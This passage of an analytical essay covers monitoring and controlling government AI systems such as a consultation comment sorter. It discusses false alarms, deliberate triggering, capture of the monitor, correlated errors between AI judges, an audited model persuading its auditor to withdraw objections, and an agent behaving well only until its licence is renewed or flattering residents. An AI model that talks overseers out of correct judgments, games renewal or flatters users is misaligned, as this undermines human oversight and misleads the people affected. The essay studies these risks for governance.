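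But accusing a machine affects people too. The vendor may lose its contract, and its engineers may come under suspicion. A MiDAS finding penalised one claimant at a time, while suspending a benefits system can delay payments to everyone who uses it. A sorter can't protest as Bauserman did. Its vendor can, but has money at stake, so the audit office might ask one of its own staff to make the best case that the alarm is false.

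### Ignored alarms and interrupted services

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An auditor who dismissed every alarm from the loose monitor without reading it would be right 86 per cent of the time. If reviewing each alarm properly takes one auditor two weeks, 58 alarms would take that auditor more than two years.

Because of fatigue, auditors can find more captured systems with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose overworked auditors dismiss half of the loose monitor's true alarms, so they find four of the ten captured systems. Another monitor might detect only 60 per cent of captured systems but wrongly flag just 0.5 per cent of honest ones. It would raise 11 alarms, of which 6 would be true, and auditors with time to investigate each one properly could find all six captured systems.

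Michigan's experience shows how quickly alarms can exceed what people can handle. A state audit found that the queue of unemployment appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), although some of that queue predated MiDAS. Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news site of the Mackinac Center, a think tank, reported from another state audit that the unemployment agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. The agency closed most of them by the end of that period, partly through automatic rules in MiDAS.

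The unfinished investigations held up payments, and the agency had paid nothing in nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 open cases. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, since fraud was widespread during the pandemic, but an open investigation doesn't establish which ones.

Suspending a system can cause delays that last much longer than the suspension. Suppose an AI system handles 5,000 benefit claims a week, and a false alarm suspends it for two weeks while auditors investigate. If staff can handle 1,000 claims a week by hand, 8,000 will be waiting when the system is restored. If the system can then process 6,000 a week while 5,000 new claims arrive, clearing the queue takes another eight weeks, so payments are delayed for ten weeks in total.

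The agency can protect existing claimants by continuing to pay them their old amounts. The Dutch authority did this when it reviewed changes to existing benefits, but new applicants got nothing until the review ended. New applicants may have no other income, so a benefits agency needs emergency payments or spare staff before it gives a monitor the power to suspend anything.

### Deliberate triggering

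Someone who wants a system taken out of use could try to make it look captured. A company that benefits from delay, a rival vendor, or a political opponent of the agency might submit inputs chosen to produce a lopsided pattern in the outputs of a system that hasn't been captured. The usual limits on false alarms don't cover this, because they hold only if nobody is choosing cases to set off the statistical tests.

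If opponents trigger alarms against just 30 of the 990 honest systems, the strict monitor's share of true alarms falls from 62 to 19 per cent, just below the 20 per cent bar. These false alarms would probably cluster around the most contested decisions, where suspending a system would do the most harm. Repeated false alarms could also lead auditors to ignore a system before someone actually captures it.

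Tests that the monitor designs itself are harder to manipulate than patterns in public submissions. An agency could therefore let those patterns trigger an audit, but require a result from the monitor's own matched pairs before suspending anything. This protection is incomplete if the monitor builds its pairs from past comments, since opponents may have written some of them. Auditors should ask who would gain from a suspension as well as who gains from the apparent bias. Neither answer proves who is responsible, because refiners could benefit from a delay without having caused it.

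### Replies to the false-alarm objection

An agency that responds in stages can audit a system after an alarm from the loose monitor and suspend it only on stronger evidence. But mild measures can become routine, and nobody may remember to end them. Dutch staff could mark a person for special handling, which sent every later application or change back for manual review. They used the mark in 447 of the 1,200 model-selected cases that the official Dutch study examined, and their guidelines didn't say clearly when to use it. The authority later deleted every mark more than a year old. Restrictions on a sorter should likewise expire unless the audit office renews them.

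A quick first stage can also clear a system wrongly. The Dutch recovery operation gave parents a fast initial test before a full assessment. The Ministerie van Financiën reports that about 14,740 parents, roughly a third of all recognised victims, failed to qualify on the fast test but did qualify after the full assessment. The full assessment used more information and gave parents more chance to tell their story. If auditors dismiss a capture alarm after a two-day review, they should keep the file and look again if another alarm follows.

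A second, independent test before suspension would remove most chance errors. Suppose this test catches 80 per cent of captured systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Applied to the loose monitor's 58 alarms, it would confirm about nine, of which 72 per cent would be true. But the two tests together would catch only about six of the ten captured systems, down from eight with the loose monitor alone.

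But if half of the false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, such as a bad baseline, the second test will repeat all of those, and only about 20 per cent of the alarms that both tests raise will be true. In Michigan, findings that an investigator had also considered were reversed much less often than findings by the computer alone, which is some support for a second check. But the investigators may have received different kinds of cases, and 44 per cent of their findings were still wrong. An investigator who averaged the same woman's wages over the same quarter would have repeated the false accusation.

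Publishing error rates would let outsiders judge whether an alarm deserves attention, but the rates are hard to measure. Within eight months, Michigan produced reversal rates of 93 per cent, 47.5 per cent, and finally 85 and 44 per cent for its two groups, because each review covered different cases. Counting successful appeals would have been a worse measure. It would have missed most of the errors, because people had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7 per cent, through appeals.

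An audit office should therefore investigate a random sample of alarms, including those that nobody contests. To estimate how many captured systems the monitor misses, the office would also have to audit systems that the monitor never flagged. This takes many audits when capture is rare. The loose monitor leaves about 942 systems unflagged, two of them captured, and a random sample of 50 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of the two.

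The agency could also run the monitor for a trial period in which alarms have no effect on the watched systems. Auditors would investigate the alarms and correct the baseline before a mistake could interrupt anyone's benefits. The Dutch authority was taking a similarly cautious approach to replacing its old model. At the time of the 2024 study, the new model was in its second pilot, and the authority planned to decide what to change before putting it into regular use.

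A trial can measure false alarms reasonably well. If the monitor tests 600 honest systems and flags none, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.5 per cent. It will learn much less about how well the monitor detects capture, since a trial on 100 systems might include only one captured system or none. The agency can plant known biases in test copies and count how many the monitor finds, but a real consultant may choose a bias that the testers didn't think of.

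Ignoring every alarm during the trial would also leave a captured system in use after the monitor had detected it, so the audit office should still be able to act on strong evidence from its own investigation. The trial would probably underestimate how often opponents could trigger false alarms, because they would have little reason to do so until the alarms had consequences.

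## Who controls the monitor?

Suppose the refiners' consultant targets the monitor instead of the comment sorter. The consultant persuades the agency to raise the alarm threshold from 28 split pairs out of 40 to 35 by arguing that false alarms waste money. The monitor's chance of catching a strong lean falls from 82 per cent to about 4 per cent. The agency can then truthfully tell residents that the sorter usually passes its weekly test, even though the sorter still favours refiners.

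An official can use the same setting to remove an honest sorter that keeps raising objections she would rather not answer. If she sets the alarm at 22 split pairs in the residents' favour, an honest sorter has about a 32 per cent chance of triggering it in each test, and about a 78 per cent chance of triggering it at least once in four weekly tests. She can then suspend the sorter and cite the alarm as her reason.

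Changing the monitor's alarm threshold leaves a record. The baseline is easier to manipulate, because people disagree in good faith about which one is fair. An official with the power to halt systems can also misuse the monitor without changing either setting, by acting only on alarms about the systems she dislikes.

The objection is that an interest strong enough to capture an agency's AI system can also capture its monitor. A monitor might make things worse. One that covers 200 systems is a more valuable target for the refiners than any single sorter, and a clean report from a captured monitor discourages journalists and auditors from looking for themselves.

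Courts and human auditors can also be captured, but few people conclude that governments should do without them. Capturing two bodies is usually harder than capturing one and leaves more witnesses. But that holds only if the two answer to different people. If the same minister appoints the heads of both the agency and the audit office, capturing the second may take very little extra effort.

### The US order on "woke AI"

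On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives the executive branch the power to define bias, judge whether a system is biased and penalise the vendor. It isn't about capture by a company, though, and it doesn't set up a statistical monitor.

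The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes DEI as including both distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It gives no example of a dogma from any other part of politics.

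Under the order, new contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to fix a breach within a reasonable time. The order also requires the president's budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors disclose ideological judgements through documents such as system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives.

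The budget office's guidance followed in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), repeated the definition of neutrality without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model and give their staff a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, for example on pairs of politically opposed prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, describes the guidance as relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

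Individual agencies have gone further. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in effect since May, contains a contract clause with a more even-handed definition. By default, an AI system must not systematically favour or disfavour any political party, ideology or viewpoint. Vendors must test for this, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check again every year. If a vendor doesn't fix a material breach in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions or seek to terminate the contract.

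That clause has much of what the refinery monitor needs, including a paired test and a power to suspend. But the vendor runs the tests and the department judges the results. The clause gives no role to an outside office and doesn't require anyone to publish anything. It also covers only viewpoints and demographic groups, so a sorter that favoured one refinery company over another could probably pass.

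The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, proposed a harsher version in March 2026. Under *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government could test a vendor's live system at any time, keep the benchmarks secret and suspend the system until satisfied. The draft also called for vendors to document known biases, including those from commercial considerations and corrupt interests, which comes closer to addressing capture than anything in the order.

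GSA revised the draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), reports that the new version no longer mentions DEI and caps the costs a vendor might have to pay. But vendors would now have to "ensure" neutrality, where the March draft asked only for commercial efforts. The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias when acting against a vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that a vendor would get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

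Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order describes an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, and another model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that such ideologies make models less accurate. At the signing, Trump said Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order also applies only to what the government buys and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

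This is a reasonable case for testing. The model whose outputs celebrated every race except one failed a matched-pair test, and an agency should want that fixed whichever party is in power.

In response to GSA's March draft, four civil liberties and democracy groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026), argue that terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" are too vague to follow, that nobody can technically define or measure ideological neutrality, and that a rule can't demand neutrality while naming disfavoured views. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* also asks what freedom from dogma would mean in practice.

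The claim about measurement goes a little too far. A prompt-pair test can measure whether a model treats two requests differently, but it can't show that the model is neutral in general, because someone has to choose the pairs. A tester who asks only about race and sex won't find a slant on oil or taxes. The charge of contradiction is stronger. Dropping "such as DEI" from the guidance and the June draft removes the contradiction in their wording, but both still implement an order that names DEI.

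The four groups also accuse the administration of using federal contracts to put political pressure on AI companies. Besides the order, they cite Trump's instruction to agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over possible use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. As the groups describe it, that halt didn't depend on a bias test, so it is weak evidence about monitors. It is still good evidence that the power to halt a system matters even without a monitor.

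In the refinery case, suppose 300 residents write that governments have placed refineries in Black neighbourhoods for decades, and call this systemic racism. The sorter marks their comments as needing a reply. The order doesn't clearly forbid a system from passing on what people wrote, but a vendor that could lose its contract may avoid the risk by retuning the sorter to file those comments under "general sentiment". If the official who sets the baseline agrees, the monitor will record the change as the removal of a bias. A later administration could do the same to refiners by classing their complaints about compliance costs as corporate propaganda.

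Residents would have trouble challenging this under the order, which states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Secret benchmarks would make a challenge even harder. Secrecy stops vendors from training models to pass the test. The government could keep most of that benefit, while giving up some control, if it lodged the questions with a court or the legislature before testing and published them once it retired them. Outsiders could then check whether it had changed the questions to suit the result.

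### Monitors that share the system's mistakes

A monitor can make the same mistakes as the system it watches, even if nobody tampers with it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

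*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, another 2025 paper, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Neither paper tested whether models share a preference for a company or party. But an agency that uses a second model to check the first shouldn't assume the check is independent.

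Shared mistakes limit what extra monitors can add. Three monitors that each catch 82 per cent of strong biases would together catch about 99 per cent if their errors were independent. If one bias in ten were of a kind that none of them recognises, such as a preference for the polished prose of corporate letters, the three would together catch only 90 per cent, even if each still caught 82 per cent alone. Adding a hundred more monitors of the same sort wouldn't raise that figure.

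Using monitors that work by different methods helps more than using monitors from different makers. A fixed program that counts split pairs isn't influenced by writing style, and human readers probably miss different things than a language model does. The agency can also check how similar its monitors are by planting known biases in a test copy of the sorter. If two monitors keep missing the same biases, the second adds little.

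In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt treats an AI agent as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates work to another party who knows more about it than they do. The usual answers are to give the agent better incentives, monitor its work and penalise misconduct. Kolt warns that these might fail for AI agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

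Kolt's warning applies more to the monitor than to a comment sorter, which an agency can rerun. If the monitor is an AI agent that chooses its own tests and writes its own reports, the audit office has again delegated work it can't easily check. A monitor that follows a fixed list of tests is less sophisticated but easier to supervise.

The system being monitored can also talk a monitor out of a correct judgment, as sometimes happened to the auditor in Strange Loop Canon's experiment. The cases covered procurement, access to restricted systems and the documents that developers publish about their models. The auditor gave wrong approvals only after the audited model had a chance to reply. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. The remaining failures were in cases that depended on interpretation, where the audited model could address the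 exact question the auditor had left open.

One remedy in the newsletter is a rule that the auditor may not withdraw an objection unless it receives new evidence or explains why the objection no longer matters. By the newsletter's own account, a strict version would also block good arguments, since people sometimes correct a mistake by looking at the same facts differently. For the refinery monitor, a sensible compromise is to let the vendor reply to the human auditors, who can ask for a new test, but not to the model that labels the comments.

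### Keeping the monitor independent

A government could make the monitor answer to more than one branch. The AI inspectors in *Rapid fire governance* would need approval from both Congress and the executive, so neither could install its own. The essay also proposes that Congress have AI as powerful as the executive's and as much computing power to run it. Human inspectors general have less protection. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired some, and Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

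Joint approval lets either branch block an appointment by rejecting every candidate. An executive with something to hide would be happy to have no inspector, so the old one should stay in place until both branches agree on a replacement. Joint approval also offers little protection when one party controls both branches, or when the refiners donate generously to both parties.

If the agency uses monitors from several makers, one dishonest company can't decide the result. But the makers may want the same thing. If the agency's next consultation is about a tax on data centres, every large AI company has a reason to prefer a summary that plays down the arguments for the tax. In that case, adding a monitor from a university or from abroad would help more than adding another commercial one.

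Open code lets residents check that the program counts what the agency says it counts. The essay also proposes opening the training data, the training process and the finished model. But the refiners' consultant can download the same program and adjust the sorter until it passes. Publishing the code but keeping the current test pairs secret makes this harder, though a consultant who knows how the monitor builds its pairs can write similar ones.

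The essay argues that open models should be less powerful than the best closed ones for safety reasons. This gap matters for a language-model judge, which might miss a subtle slant in a stronger model's prose, but not for a program that counts split pairs.

Citizens, rather than officials, could choose the baseline. The essay favours citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people discuss a policy and make recommendations. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are more cautious. They examine exercises run by AI companies, such as one in which Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. In such exercises, the sponsor usually decides what people may discuss and whether to follow their advice. The participants may not represent everyone the system affects, and pressure to reach agreement can hide that some of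 them lost.

An agency's panel could have the same faults. If one adult in 500 lives close to a refinery, a random panel of 100 people has about an 82 per cent chance of including none of them. The agency can reserve seats for residents, but then it has to decide how many seats refiners get. The agency could also ask the panel to choose between two baselines that both suit the refiners.

Cohen and Suzor don't reject panels, but they want outside groups to be able to challenge the results. This requires freedom to organise, divided power, and sources of information that the organisation in charge doesn't control. A residents' group could, for example, obtain the monitor's log, run its own test and demand a public ruling on the baseline. Refiners could do the same, and they have more lawyers, so a right to challenge may help them most unless residents get money for experts.

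Funding is also a way to control the monitor. *Signals in the Noise* calls sustained funding from outside the AI industry the most valuable structural change, and suggests that philanthropists could provide it at first. The paper is about detecting AI systems that escape human control, but a monitor that detects capture has the same problem if it depends on a vendor's goodwill.

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which Strange Loop Canon uses as an analogy. The factories had been choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. In a field experiment, economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the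 auditors' pay mattered.

A refinery agency could copy this by charging every vendor a fee and letting the audit office choose who does the testing. A protected budget would stop a minister from punishing the office for an unwelcome alarm. It would also keep a captured monitor running, so someone outside the office should still review its work every few years.

*Rapid fire governance* addresses the more distant problem of how to trust an AI auditor that humans can no longer check. It proposes a "trust relay", in which humans would audit the first highly capable systems while people are still responsible for building them, and each generation of systems would then audit the next. The essay stresses that the relay has to start before AI development becomes fully automatic, because nobody can add a trusted first link later.

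The obvious weakness is that errors accumulate. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of letting a serious flaw through, and nobody repairs it, a chain has about a 40 per cent chance of being flawed after ten handovers. The essay proposes running several chains from different developers that check one another, so that a healthy chain can expose a broken one and help repair it. With three independent chains, the chance that all are flawed is about 6 per cent.

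But the chance that at least two are flawed is about 35 per cent. If those two have the same flaw, they can outvote the sound one. Similar training data would make a shared flaw more likely. A hidden loyalty that the human auditors missed at the start would also pass down the chain with their approval. The essay doesn't report any test of the idea.

Combining remedies is sensible, but they may all fail together. Ordinary institutions face several separate checks, such as having to answer for their decisions and being open to correction. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a hypothetical government body run by a superintelligent AI, and argues that these checks stop being separate if people can't understand what the body does, because every check relies on the same human ability to oversee it. The argument is theoretical, and a comment sorter is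 nowhere near superintelligent. But if Congress, a citizen panel and a court all read the same log, whoever edits the log can mislead all three. A second body should therefore keep its own copy of the log and draw its own sample of comments.

### Giving the decision to the people affected

A more radical answer is to let the people affected by an AI system start and stop it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) work out a mechanism for this mathematically but haven't tested it. In each period, verified people can contribute a special currency to one pool if they want an AI agent to run, or to another if they want it stopped. The agent holds no currency.

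The mechanism doesn't simply add up the contributions. It takes the square root of each one, adds the roots and squares the total. For contributions c₁ to cₙ, a side's effective support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each, for a total of 20, and one objector gives 36. The square root of each supporter's contribution is 2. These roots add up to 10, which is squared to give the supporters an effective support of 100. The same calculation gives the objector only 36. The agent may therefore run if the margin is wide enough, the supporters meet a minimum level of support and the agent stays within certified safety limits.

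Starting an agent can require a wider margin than keeping it running, so that it doesn't switch on and off with every small change in opinion. Suppose the agent needs a margin of 50 to start and 20 to continue. The example's margin of 64 is enough to start it. If the objector gives 64 units in the next period, the margin falls to 36 and the agent keeps running. He would have to give just over 80 to stop it alone, but five objectors could stop it by giving 4 units each, or 20 in total.

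The chips that the agent runs on would enforce the result. If supporters win, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and the chips won't run it without one. More support means more computing, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately. The licence expires at the end of the period, so officials couldn't keep a rejected system running by ignoring the decision. Chandra and colleagues note that chips with this kind of control exist as prototypes.

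This reduces, but does not eliminate, the power of concentrated wealth. One person who gives 10,000 units has the same effective support as 50 people who give 4 units each, 200 in total. In the model, people can hold unequal amounts of the currency, so a government would need to issue equal amounts to everyone and stop people from selling them.

Collusion is a bigger problem. If the lone objector hands his 36 units to nine employees, who contribute 4 each, his side's effective support rises from 36 to 324. Checking identities wouldn't stop this, because the employees are real people. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents both collusion and fake identities. Refiners, who have thousands of employees, would be well placed to exploit any gap in that system.

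The safety evaluators would also have great power, because an agent can't start without their certification, however much public support it has. That is sensible if the agent is dangerous, but a group that captured the evaluators could block any system it disliked.

Chandra and colleagues restrict the mechanism to agents with reversible effects, verifiable outcomes, and a definable community of users and other affected people. A sorter for one town's planning applications might qualify, but one for a national soot limit is a worse fit because almost everyone breathes the air and people may never agree on whether a summary was fair.

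The main problem left open is that the agent may manipulate the people who govern it. The mechanism is adapted from schemes for funding public projects such as bridges, but unlike a bridge, an AI agent can talk to the people voting on it. They decide whether to support it partly from its past behaviour, so it could behave well just until they had renewed its licence.

Manipulation can also be unintentional. Suppose the sorter also answers residents' questions about what happened to their comments, and its vendor trains it on their approval ratings. The sorter may learn to give reassuring answers, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. Residents would keep paying for a system that files their objections under "general sentiment". The agency could bar the sorter from discussing itself and send residents the monitor's results instead, but residents would then rely on whoever controls the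 monitor.
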